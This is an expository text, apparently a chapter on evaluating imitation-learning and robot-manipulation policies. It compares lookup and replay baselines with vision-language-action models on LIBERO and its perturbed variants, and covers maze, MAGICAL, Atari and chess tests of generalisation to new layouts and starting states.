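Training and test states remain similar after the first step. Across whole episodes, they differed by 0.0023 in Hopper and by 0.0475 in the maze environment that Gavenski and Rodrigues built as an alternative. Measuring this distance can't replace running the baseline, because the raw figure for Hopper is about 60 times that for CartPole, yet lookup still almost matched the expert in Hopper.

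### Choosing the distance

A lookup policy is only as good as its idea of similarity. Suppose a state consists of a gripper's position, where 0.1 metres matters, and its velocity, which varies by several metres per second. In a plain sum the velocity swamps the position, and the "nearest" state may have the gripper in the wrong place. The usual correction divides each feature j by its standard deviation σ_j in the demonstrations:

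d(s, s') = Σ over j of |s_j − s'_j| / σ_j

This still counts related features more than once, for example when three joints always move together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by also accounting for how the features vary together.

Robots often have several kinds of input, and an evaluator has to decide how much each counts. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, built a lookup policy for LIBERO that combines camera images, the arm's position, the written instruction, the time and recent history. For most of these inputs, they divided the distance by the median distance between two recorded moments of the same task, then multiplied each by an adjustable weight.

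Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly because a small object that determines the right action may occupy only a few pixels. When Grachev and colleagues compared raw images shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, success fell from 91.7% to 57.2%. It fell to zero on ten tasks that all use the same scene, which contains several small objects. Evaluators therefore usually pass each image through a trained neural network and compare the features it computes.

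Lookup on learned features began as a serious way to control robots. Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, called their version VINN. They collected 71 demonstrations of people opening kitchen cabinets with a hand-held grabber. They then trained an image network on the video frames, without the actions, to give similar features to differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same frame. For a new image with features e, VINN finds the k nearest frames, with features e_i and actions a_i, and outputs

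â = Σ exp(−‖e − e_i‖) × a_i / Σ exp(−‖e − e_i‖)

which is an average that gives closer frames more weight. In 30 trials on the cabinets from the demonstrations, VINN opened the door 80% of the time. Behavioural cloning on the same features managed 53%, and cloning trained directly on the images never opened it.

Lookup's success depended on the features it used. With features from a network trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it failed to open any doors. Yet its squared error on held-out demonstrations was 0.098, only slightly higher than VINN's 0.092. An evaluator who compared only prediction errors would have thought the two about equally good.

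Pari and colleagues also tried a form of replay that outputs the experts' average action at each time step. On a pushing dataset, its error on held-out actions was 0.212, lower than VINN's 0.243. This is a good reason to run both replay and lookup baselines.

ImageNet features failed on real cabinets but worked in LIBERO, where Grachev and colleagues found that features from DINOv2, a newer image network, did worse (83.4%). I doubt a network's general reputation predicts which features suit a given benchmark, so it is worth trying several.

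The lookup's success rate also depends on the number of neighbours, k. On LIBERO, it succeeded in 78.6% of episodes with k = 1 and 92.7% with k = 24. But an average of 24 actions may be an action that no expert took, and it may be a bad one if half the experts went left around an obstacle and half went right. An evaluator should therefore report results for both k = 1, which strictly tests whether stored actions are enough, and larger values, which test recall plus blending.

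All these choices let the evaluator inflate the baseline's score by tuning it on the test. Grachev and colleagues tuned theirs on ten of the 50 official starts for each task. Their baseline scored 91.6% on the other 40, so the tuning did little to inflate the score here.

### How much of LIBERO lookup can solve

Grachev and colleagues compared their lookup with nine public vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. Each policy ran 2,000 episodes. These are the success rates, in per cent, for lookup and π0.5, the best of the nine, on LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

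| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, nearest neighbour only | 77.2 | 90.6 | 86.2 | 60.4 | 78.6 |
| Lookup, 13 neighbours | 88.0 | 99.8 | 97.6 | 81.4 | 91.7 |
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 97.7 |

On average, blended lookup scores within 6 points of the best model and above three others, although some of the public models scored below their published results. This average hides large differences between the task groups. On Object and Goal, π0.5 leads blended lookup by at most 0.2 points, so those tasks can hardly show any benefit from generalising. On the longer tasks in Long, π0.5 leads by 14.8 points.

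Removing an input from the lookup shows which tasks need that input. Without the instruction, lookup still succeeded in 99.6% of Object episodes but in only 8.8% of Goal episodes, where ten tasks share one scene. So a high score on Object is not evidence that a policy understands instructions.

The result also depends on the number of demonstrations. With a tenth of the data, blended lookup fell to 77.4% overall and 48.6% on Long. Grachev and colleagues warn that LIBERO's dense demonstrations may favour lookup, and that lookup cannot go beyond what its memory contains.

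### What follows from a strong or a weak baseline

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) states that a score is evidence of a capability only if every policy that reaches a comparable score has that capability. A single lookup policy that matches the best policies is therefore enough to show that a high score on the benchmark is not evidence of generalisation.

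It doesn't show that the other policies memorised. Jiang and colleagues compare this to a written driving test that someone can pass by memorising the answer key. Passing is then no evidence of skill, but plenty of people who pass can drive. The same point follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of generalising, after the score = odds before × P(score | generalises) / P(score | memorises)

If a policy that memorises and one that generalises would both score about 99.8%, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the score should barely change the evaluator's belief about which kind of policy produced it.

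A benchmark that lookup can solve is still useful for finding faults. One of the nine VLAs, π0, succeeded in 71.9% of LIBERO episodes, about 20 points below blended lookup. Something clearly went wrong with that model or its setup, whether or not the model can generalise.

A low baseline score is harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have built a bad baseline. In *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (Mishra and Manchester, 2026), copying the nearest neighbour succeeded in 14% of episodes on the simulated task Square and 1% on another, Transport. The paper's own method is a diffusion policy that also needs no training, because each noise-removal step moves the action towards a weighted average of recorded actions. With the same demonstrations, it succeeded in 80% of episodes on Square and 59% on Transport.

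Grachev and colleagues ran lookup on image features taken from inside π0. Lookup succeeded 86.9% of the time with features from before π0 was trained on LIBERO, and 17.9% of the time with features from afterwards. An evaluator who had tried only the later features would have wrongly concluded that lookup could not solve LIBERO.

The same caution applies to other simple baselines. Jiang and colleagues tested a small trained network that cannot read instructions and receives only the task's number. It scored between 92.4% and 100% on LIBERO's four groups, but 0% on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark whose usual training data come from real robots. They concluded from this that SimplerEnv has no such shortcut. In the same paper, though, even smaller networks, one per task, reached 94.8% on SimplerEnv after training on 120 scripted demonstrations recorded in simulation under conditions close to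 those of the test. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a separate flaw in the benchmark, but it also shows that one baseline's failure doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

A policy that beats a weak lookup may still be memorising. The trained network may retrieve stored actions using a better measure of similarity than the evaluator's. π0.5's 14.8-point lead on Long could come from better matching, smoother blending or real generalisation, and we can't tell which from the success rates.

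For this reason the evaluator should try hard to make lookup succeed, and report its strongest version alongside the policy. It also helps to list the test starts on which both baselines fail, since policies can still differ on them. The evaluator should draw up this list before looking at the policy's results, and run each baseline several times if the simulator is noisy. The policy's success rate on these starts is informative, but its lead over lookup is not, because the evaluator chose them because lookup fails on them. LIBERO's Long tasks should have a fair number of such starts. MountainCar would have almost none, since the replays averaged six standard deviations above the pass mark, and the evaluator would need a different test.

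## Testing on new layouts and new starting states

When an agent can solve a benchmark by replaying or looking up stored actions, the evaluator needs test episodes that those actions cannot solve. The evaluator can change the context, for example by moving the walls, or keep the context and start the agent in a state that the demonstrations don't contain.

### Building sets of mazes that provably differ

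Gavenski and Rodrigues designed their maze environment, Labyrinth, for tests of this kind. Each maze is a graph in which tiles are nodes, open passages are edges and walls are missing edges. The agent gets an image of the whole maze, showing the start, the goal and its own position, and moves up, down, left or right. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is and uses up a time step.

An evaluator can use the graph to check that training and test mazes differ. Many benchmarks just generate levels from different random seeds, which doesn't guarantee that they differ. The evaluator can build the training and test sets as follows.

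1. Write each context as a complete specification, such as the list of open passages plus the start and goal tiles.
2. Compute a hash of the specification (a short code derived from it) and discard any maze whose hash is already in one of the sets.
3. Solve every maze by search, to confirm that the goal is reachable and to record the best actions from every tile.
4. Train on the first set, make all choices about the model on the second (the validation set), and run the third (the test set) once at the end.
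5. Build further test sets that change one thing at a time, such as only the walls or only the start.

Different hashes show only that two mazes are not identical. Adding a wall in a dead end changes the hash but leaves the route the same. Reflecting a maze across the diagonal from start to goal usually changes the hash too, but the solution is the same except that "up" and "right" are swapped.

Gavenski and Rodrigues acknowledge that small mazes with different walls often share a route, and that most actions are "up" or "right" in their standard setting, where the start is at the lower left and the goal at the upper right. On a three-by-three floor, only 12 routes between those corners avoid revisiting a tile, so the 32 test mazes of that size need at most 12 different solutions. Behavioural cloning solved 53% of the three-by-three training mazes and 66% of the test mazes. For each test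 maze, the evaluator should therefore also record how many of its walls differ from those of the most similar training maze, and whether any demonstrated route is open in it.

### Six methods on a hundred mazes

Gavenski and Rodrigues compared six methods on five-by-five mazes, with 100 mazes in each set. Behavioural cloning and DAgger were described earlier. GAIL trains a policy against a second network, which learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. SQIL is reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the demonstrations. BCO and IUPE use only the expert's states and infer the actions. The table below gives the success rates in per cent. The last two columns show results with the same walls but a new start, and with the same walls but a new start and goal.

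| Method | Training mazes | Validation mazes | Test mazes | New start | New start and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 37 | 6 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| DAgger | 57 | 5 | 4 | 62 | 0 |
| GAIL | 61 | 9 | 3 | 68 | 0 |
| BCO | 70 | 2 | 3 | 73 | 0 |
| SQIL | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| IUPE | 75 | 21 | 5 | 80 | 0 |

The average episodic reward (AER) is a poor summary of these results. Each step subtracts 0.1 divided by the number of tiles, or 0.004 here. Reaching the goal adds 1 plus the total step penalty for the shortest route, so an agent that takes that route scores 1. An agent that never reaches the goal scores about −4, the penalty for 1,000 steps.

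There is almost nothing in between if the policy always takes its most probable action. Once such a policy returns to a tile, it repeats the same loop until time runs out, so it arrives within 24 moves or not at all. This is why behavioural cloning's AER of −2.11 on the training mazes is so close to 0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × (−4) = −2.15. Probably no single episode scored anywhere near that. (IUPE's reported AER on its training mazes, 0.27, does not fit its 75% success rate, so the success rates are safer to compare.)

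The low test scores are not evidence of memorisation, because behavioural cloning also failed on 63 of the 100 mazes it had trained on, even after 1,000 passes through the data. An agent that had memorised its demonstrations would have solved all 100. A random policy would probably have done better on the test mazes. In a maze without loops, an agent that moves at random needs on average about 50 steps for each move of the route, so it would need about 400 steps for an eight-move route and would usually finish within the 1,000-step limit. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from policies getting stuck, and reporting a random baseline would have helped.

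IUPE's drop from 21% on the validation mazes to 5% on the test mazes is unlikely to be due to chance. Both sets come from the same generator, so neither should be harder. If the researchers used the validation scores to pick the best version of the model, that could explain part of the gap. A separate test set is used to avoid this bias.

All six methods scored three to seven points higher from new starts than from the demonstrated one. IUPE's 80% is weak evidence of generalisation, because a random start is usually closer to the goal and the agent may soon join a demonstrated route. The zeros in the last column are also less informative than they look, because every demonstration ended in the upper-right corner and was therefore as consistent with "go to the upper-right corner" as with "go to the goal tile".

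### Did the best network learn to navigate?

To test whether Labyrinth was too hard, Gavenski and Rodrigues trained behavioural cloning for 10,000 passes instead of 1,000. The agent then solved 100% of the training mazes, 41% of the validation mazes and 34% of the test mazes. With ResNet-18, a deeper image network, it solved 100%, 56% and 53%. Because the deeper network raised the validation and test scores without closing the gap to the training mazes, they concluded that it had learned better features for picking actions but had not learned to navigate.

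This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A policy that gets stuck after any loop needs at least eight good decisions in a row to solve a maze. If its errors were independent, a 53% success rate would correspond to about 92% good decisions, and a 2% success rate to about 61%. The network must also have used the walls in some way rather than replaying one fixed route, unless about half of the test mazes happened to leave the same route open.

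The network may still have done something much simpler than planning a path. Because the corners are fixed, it could have stored a set of common routes and used the walls to pick one. It could also have learned a local rule, such as "go up if the way is open, otherwise go right". When Gavenski and Rodrigues looked up which training images the weaker networks treated as most similar to a test image, the agent in those images was often on a different tile with similar walls around it, which points towards local rules.

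Three simple checks would help separate these explanations. The first is to measure the success rate on test mazes where no demonstrated route is open, since recall of whole routes fails there. The second is to run the local rule as a baseline. The third is to place the agent in dead ends, where it has to move away from the goal's corner to get out. Gavenski and Rodrigues did not report any of these checks for the ResNet, or its results with new goals.

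The network may also have had too few mazes to learn from. Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, trained networks on the shortest paths through up to 100,000 mazes. Networks that learned by filling in hidden parts of the path needed only 25,000 five-by-five mazes to produce the exact path on every held-out maze of that size, while those that predicted the path step by step needed all 100,000. On ten-by-ten mazes, the first kind still produced the exact path every time, but the second did so only 45% of the time.

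These networks read a text description of the maze and wrote out the whole path, so the comparison with Labyrinth is loose. But their results show that learning from expert paths alone can produce a policy that solves new small mazes. Nolte and colleagues also found that storing position information in 32 bits instead of 16 raised accuracy on 30-by-30 mazes from 40% to 93.8%, so a low score can result from a technical detail such as numerical precision. The Labyrinth results support only the narrower conclusion that 100 mazes with fixed corners were not enough for the networks trained on them to navigate reliably.

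### How far from training a policy still works

A single success rate on new mazes gives no idea of how different a maze can be before the policy fails. Gavenski and colleagues propose measuring this with the *generalisation boundary*. Let SR(d) be the success rate averaged over all test contexts at distance d from the training contexts, and let p be the lowest acceptable success rate. The boundary is

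δ(p) = the largest d for which SR(d) ≥ p

Two agents with the same overall success rate can have different boundaries. One might always succeed up to some distance and always fail beyond it, while the other gets gradually worse as the distance grows.

The definition has a flaw, because it doesn't require the policy to succeed at the distances in between. Suppose that a policy has success rates of 0.98, 0.60, 0.92 and 0.30 at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. For p = 0.9 its boundary is 3, even though it fails 40% of the time at distance 2. A safer version is

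δ*(p) = the largest d for which SR(d′) ≥ p at every tested distance d′ ≤ d

which gives 1 in this example.

Taking the largest passing distance also lets a policy pass by luck. Suppose a policy's true success rate is 0.85 at each of five distances and the evaluator tests 20 contexts at each. The policy should fail a 0.9 threshold at every distance, but at any one distance it has a 40% chance of succeeding in at least 18 of the 20 contexts. It has about a 93% chance of passing at one or more of the five, in which case the original definition gives a boundary. Testing at more distances raises that chance.

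The distance measure also gives the same value to changes that affect the policy differently. On the five-by-five floor, one new wall across the stored route can defeat a policy that relies on recall, while one far from the route has no effect. Both changes have distance 1, so SR(1) averages over them. It is therefore better to publish the whole curve than a single number, with the number of contexts at each distance and a separate curve for each kind of change.

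When a context consists of numbers such as physical parameters, the evaluator can distinguish new values inside the training range from values outside it. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) does this by testing reinforcement-learning agents on three versions of each of six simulated tasks, including CartPole and Hopper. The "deterministic" version has fixed parameters, the "random" version draws each parameter from a range around its usual value, and the "extreme" version draws each from just outside that range. An agent trained on the random version has to interpolate when tested on that version and extrapolate when tested on the extreme one.

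Packer and colleagues found that ordinary algorithms interpolated fairly well, and confirmed that extrapolation was harder. The extreme version of their design makes every parameter unusual at once, so it never tests a context with one unusual parameter and several ordinary ones, even though such contexts may be more common in use.

### MAGICAL and the Imitator Game

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early benchmark for testing imitation learning under controlled changes. A simulated robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace. In each of eight tasks, all demonstrations start from one fixed arrangement, and the test variants change one aspect of it. "Jitter" shifts the robot and the objects by up to 5% of the possible range, while "Layout" places them at random. Scores run from 0, for doing nothing, to 1.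 The agents learned from ten demonstrations per task.

| Method | Demonstrated arrangement | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Behavioural cloning, no altered copies of images | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Behavioural cloning, fixed overhead view | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

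Jitter is an easy test to run for memorised action sequences, because it leaves every object almost where it was. Training on shifted, rotated and recoloured copies of the images helped behavioural cloning with Jitter but hardly at all with Layout, where the robot needs different movements. This suggests that a policy can learn to tolerate small changes in its input images without learning to plan a new movement.

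The averages don't show how the agents failed. Toyer and colleagues watched the agents and found that some made the same motion wherever the objects were. In a task that required pushing one odd-coloured block out of its region, the agent always drove in a similar forward arc. On random layouts, scores were close to zero in every task except the simplest, which was to drive into a marked region.

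In that task, policies whose camera view moved with the robot learned to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward, which works from almost anywhere. Policies with a fixed overhead view often spun in place or got stuck in a corner when the region moved. Both learned from the same demonstrations, so how an agent receives its observations can determine whether it learns a rule that generalises.

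A newer benchmark, from *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026), shows a robot a video of a person doing a task and then puts the robot in its own scene. The benchmark has four levels of change, graded by how much of the demonstration the robot can still copy.

- At L0, the scene matches the video closely enough for the same motion to work.
- At L1, the objects are the same but in different places.
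- At L2, an object gives way to another of the same kind, such as loose tea for a tea bag.
- At L3, the replacement has a different function, so the robot has to pursue the purpose in another way, for instance by filling a cup from a tap instead of a teapot.

A scene counts as L0 rather than L1 only if copying the demonstrated motion would succeed there. The robot is not given the level. Across nine models, performance was stable from L0 to L2 and collapsed at L3.

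The stability up to L2 is weaker evidence of generalisation than it sounds, because the training data contain robot episodes at all four levels. The results on entirely new tasks are more informative, where every model succeeded less than 13% of the time without further training, although ten paired demonstrations of the new task improved this a lot. Zhou and colleagues have so far used only one substitution per task at each level, so it is hard to know whether L3 is difficult in general or only with some of the chosen replacements.

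Test sets graded by difficulty do not always contain unseen contexts. MimicGen, a set of simulated robot tasks, has up to three distributions of starting states for each task, D0 to D2, with increasingly hard object placements. *MinInter* (2026) describes running policies on all three to assess robustness, but it generated 1,000 training trajectories for each variant. If a policy is trained on D2 data and tested on D2 starts, the test measures how well it handles harder placements. Training on D0 alone and testing on D1 and D2 would measure generalisation.

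### Putting an agent into states it would not reach

Even in a familiar context, an agent that follows its own policy visits only a small part of the state space. Witty and colleagues developed several ways to test an agent in states outside that part. Their agents learned by reinforcement learning, but the procedures also apply to imitation learning because they require only that the tester can control the environment.

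*Random actions.* The agent plays for n steps, the evaluator replaces its next k actions with random ones, and then the agent carries on. Witty and colleagues used k = 10 and k = 20, and values of n from 100 to 900.

In a *handover from another player*, a person or a different agent plays the first n steps, and then the tested agent takes over. Four people played 30 games each to provide the human starting states, and five differently trained agents supplied starting states for one another.

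The evaluator can edit the state directly by moving, adding or removing something. This can create states that no sequence of actions would reach from the usual start. It also lets the evaluator change one thing at a time, whereas a state taken over from another player usually differs in many ways.

Witty and colleagues applied all of these to Amidar, an Atari game like Pac-Man. The player earns points for moving along each line segment of a grid for the first time and has to avoid five enemies. They rebuilt the game as a simulator so that they could edit its state. The agent's network was a version of DQN, which learns to predict the total future reward of each action.

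The agent did much worse in altered states, even though nobody had picked the changes to fool it. In one example, marking a single segment as already crossed brought the player closer to finishing the level but cut the agent's reward by about a factor of ten. The worst results came from filling in segments and from moving the player's starting position. In those states the agent mostly stood still and often lost before completing a single segment.

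A low reward could also mean that an altered state is hard for any agent. Witty and colleagues therefore trained a new agent on each kind of altered state and compared its reward with what the original agent earned in the normal game.

| Edit | Reward of the agent trained on it, as a share of normal |
|---|---|
| One line segment added | 94% |
| Player starts in a random safe place | 90% |
| One to four segments already filled in | 77% |
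| One enemy shifted along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

The first four figures show that good play was possible in those states, so difficulty doesn't explain the original agent's collapse. The last figure is puzzling because fewer enemies should make the game easier. It probably reflects a problem in training that agent. A retrained agent's poor performance is only weak evidence that good play was impossible, because the training itself may have failed.

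More varied training helped most. An agent that began each training game with 50 random actions did better than the standard agent in every condition, and earned almost twice the reward from human starts and from edited states. Training for longer raised the reward in the normal game but slightly lowered it in the other conditions.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes a later tool that applies direct edits on a much larger scale. It changes values in the game's memory to create more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. Most of the variations simplify the game, so a person should do at least as well as before. If an agent does worse on a simplified game, extra difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

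### Adapting these procedures to imitation

An evaluator can use the same interventions on an imitation policy, with a few changes. The first is needed because the number of random actions is a poor measure of how far a state lies from the demonstrations. Random moves tend to cancel out, so 20 of them may leave a robot only a few tiles from where it started, on a tile the expert also visited.

Human starts need particular care because the demonstrators were often human too, so a state from another person's episode may be nearly identical to a recorded one. Random actions used to create starting states can end an episode early by breaking something or crashing. If the evaluator discards those episodes, the remaining test states will be safer than average, so it is worth reporting how many were discarded.

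Some policies use several recent observations or commit to a sequence of actions in advance. After a handover, the evaluator should clear any actions still waiting to be executed and decide whether to keep the observation history. The Amidar agents received the last four frames, so an agent that took over from a person also saw that person's most recent moves. Testing with the real history could give different results from testing with a blank one, so the evaluator should report which was used.

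Imitation learning makes it easier to check whether an altered state is solvable, because there is already an expert. If the expert can take over in that state and succeed, the state is solvable. A planner with full access to the simulator can provide the same check, as the rule-based driver did in *Fail2Drive*. When neither is available, the evaluator can collect demonstrations from the altered states and train a comparison policy on them, which is closest to what Witty and colleagues did.

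*Beyond Imitation* (2026) includes such a test with π0.5, the vision-language-action model that led the comparison on LIBERO. Three ways of adapting the model to a real pick-and-place task gave similar success from familiar starting poses, but their results differed when the robot started in a pose outside the training range. The version trained only on real demonstrations got sharply worse. Adding simulated demonstrations helped, and adding reinforcement learning in simulation helped most.

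### Scoring the first actions after the handover

The evaluator should score the first few actions after the handover separately, because the agent may soon return to familiar states. This scoring window can have a length fixed in advance, or it can last until the agent comes within a set distance of a demonstrated state. The evaluator should leave out any reward from before the handover, because the tested policy did not produce it.

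In Labyrinth the right actions are known. Let h(s) be the number of moves from tile s to the goal by the shortest route, which a search backwards from the goal gives for every tile. If action a takes the agent from s to s′, the cost of that action is

c(s, a) = 1 + h(s′) − h(s)

The penalty is 0 for a best action, 1 for walking into a wall and 2 for a step in the wrong direction. More than one action may be best, and the policy should get full credit for any of them.

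Because the evaluator can place the agent on any tile, it can score individual decisions throughout a maze as well as after handovers. A hundred five-by-five mazes provide 2,400 decisions but only 100 episode outcomes. Decisions in the same maze are not independent, so they provide less than 24 times as much information, but they show where the agent makes errors. Results for tiles on a demonstrated route should be reported separately from results for other tiles. Gavenski and Rodrigues built Labyrinth to allow this kind of scoring but published only episode-level results.

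When no table of best actions exists, an expert can judge the policy's choices. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) used the chess program Stockfish as the expert. They removed every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens, then trained a network by behavioural cloning on about 528 million positions, each labelled with Stockfish's preferred move. They tested the network on single moves in unfamiliar positions, including starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row.

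| Positions | Legal move | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| More pieces of one type than at the start | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

The network had clearly learned something general about the rules, because it made a legal move nine times out of ten on boards with 15 knights, which were unlike anything in its training. But it chose much worse moves on those boards, matching Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. A single score for "good moves" would have hidden the difference between how well it followed the rules and how well it played.

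Scores like these should be compared with chance. Mészáros and colleagues point out that in Chess960 starting positions, Stockfish and the network in practice choose among only about 12 moves. A random pick from 12 would be in the top ten 83% of the time, so the network's 88.8% is only about six points above chance. Matching the first choice is informative only where one move is clearly best, as in chess puzzles. The network found the best move 70.5% of the time on ordinary puzzles and 67.7% of the time on puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces, a very small drop.

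Results from whole games were less clear. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. On the website Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that human opponents also rely on memorised openings and so play worse from a shuffled start too. For an earlier, smaller network, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that the rating against other programs fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960. Unlike a score for the first move, a game result depends on the opponent and on dozens of later moves in more familiar positions.

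The evaluator still needs the outcome of the whole episode. Walking into a wall counts as a one-step error, because an expert who took over would lose only one step. But if the robot's policy always chooses the same action on the same tile, the robot will keep walking into that wall until the episode ends. It could choose correctly on 23 of the maze's 24 tiles and still never reach the dock from any start whose route crosses the remaining tile.

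## Changing the scene or the instruction to see whether the behaviour changes

A new maze differs from the training mazes in many ways, so a failure there can have many causes. An evaluator can learn more by changing one thing between two episodes. Suppose the robot on the tiles has reached its dock. The evaluator moves the dock to another corner and runs the episode again. The right actions are now different, but a robot that has memorised its demonstrations will drive to the old corner. The evaluator then puts the dock back and repaints the floor. The right actions are now the same as in the first episode, and a robot that has learned the task will still reach the dock.

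The evaluator needs to test both relevant changes, which alter the right action, and irrelevant ones, which don't. A robot with its camera covered drives the same route whatever the colour of the floor, so it would score as perfectly robust on a test that changed only the paint. A robot that reacts to everything, including paint, would pass a test that checked only whether the route changed when the dock moved. The evaluator therefore needs to measure the robot's success separately after each kind of change.

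### Why LIBERO's test resembles its training data

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, the simulated robot-arm benchmark that lookup nearly solved. Its four usual groups contain ten tasks each, with 50 human demonstrations per task. In the Spatial tasks, the arm has to put a particular bowl on a plate. In the Object tasks, it has to put a named grocery item in a basket. The Goal tasks all use one scene, and the Long tasks have several steps.

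*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the instruction, objects, surroundings and goal are the same at test time as in training. Only the starting positions differ, and not by much. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that in six of the ten Object tasks, the item to pick up is in the same place at all 50 test starts. In the other four, its position varies by at most 1.9 cm. Every test position lies within 4.8 mm of one in the demonstrations.

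*Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes LIBERO as a testbed for lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another. Researchers in this setting have to retest the robot on earlier tasks to see whether it has forgotten them. The problem arose when researchers started to use the same scores as evidence of general skill.

### LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues altered the LIBERO tasks and tested three VLAs, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 episodes per task. All three succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard test.

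When the bottle of salad dressing named in the instruction was removed, the robot arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air. When a can of alphabet soup was put there instead, the arm picked up the soup. When the instruction was replaced with "xxx" or a random string of letters, the arm made nearly the same motion and fetched the salad dressing. A policy that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on failed when a single instruction combined the two tasks.

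They then moved the object away from its usual position by increasing amounts. Success rates fell to zero beyond about 0.2 units of displacement for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for π0.5. (These are 20 and 40 cm if the unit is a metre, as is usual in this simulator.) The arm often went to the object's usual position anyway, which is better evidence of recall than the failure is.

The full benchmark separately changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. Changing the positions or the task lowered performance the most. On the Goal tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two models never did, a difference that the standard scores had not shown.

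Zhou and colleagues also write that the models are severely sensitive to small changes in wording. Their own results don't support this for π0, which scores almost exactly as a policy would if it ignored every change. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), which tabulates the results, lists π0 at 90.5% both with reworded instructions and with restyled objects, but at 0% both with moved objects and on changed tasks.

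### Scores at the end of 2026

The 2025 results are no longer the state of the art. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a broad comparison in which its own model scores best. That model succeeds in 99.4% of standard LIBERO episodes. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-PRO, in per cent, for policies trained only on LIBERO's standard demonstrations. The first row shows a hypothetical policy that is perfect on the standard test and repeats the same motion after every change.

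| Policy | Objects restyled | Objects moved | Instruction reworded | Task changed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every change | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| π0 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 45.3 |
| X-VLA | 79.0 | 0.8 | 96.8 | 6.8 | 45.8 |
| π0.5 | 85.4 | 28.2 | 95.5 | 25.3 | 58.6 |
| CogACT2 | 87.7 | 32.7 | 98.9 | 33.5 | 63.2 |

The average is a poor guide because a policy can score 50% without reacting to any change. CogACT2's 63.2% is only 13 points above that. Some papers also include the unaltered tasks in the average, which would raise such a policy's score to 60%. In *An Action Is Worth One Patch*, for example, π0's average is 54.7%, which is below that score.

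Scores for moved objects and changed tasks have improved from zero to about a third, but the best policy in the table still fails about two times out of three when the right action changes.

Published scores for the same model can also differ. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses results from Zhou and colleagues to report a score of only 0.75% for π0.5 on changed tasks, while Liang and colleagues list 25.3%. The model's run settings may account for some of the gap.

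LIBERO-Plus, another extension from 2025, mostly tests irrelevant changes. Its 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks change the camera view, lighting, background, image noise, wording, object layout or the arm's starting pose, but not the task itself. For policies trained only on standard LIBERO, *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists overall success rates of 15.6% for OpenVLA, 53.6% for π0 and 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA. CogACT2 reaches 94.6%. When only the camera view changed, OpenVLA succeeded 0.8% of the time and CogACT2 91.1%.

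Robustness to irrelevant changes has improved much faster than adaptation to relevant ones, at least in this simulator. The two categories overlap somewhat, because a new layout or starting pose also calls for a slightly different movement. CogACT2 scores 90.2% and 93.0% on those variants, so it can adjust its movements to some extent.

LIBERO-Plus also sorts its variants into five difficulty levels. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports a fall from 80.4% at level 1 to 53.3% at level 5 for its own policy. Part of any such fall is expected, because the benchmark sets the levels by how well a group of models did.

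### Harder changes and better training data

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus usually change one thing at a time, but in a real kitchen the layout, the crockery and the wording of the request may all be new at once. In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore add changes cumulatively over five levels. Level 1 shifts objects slightly, and level 2 shifts them further. Level 3 rearranges them, for instance by swapping the target with another object. Level 4 adds unfamiliar and confusingly similar objects, and level 5 rewords the instruction. They also recorded new training data, 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes, so that the scene alone no longer determines the task.

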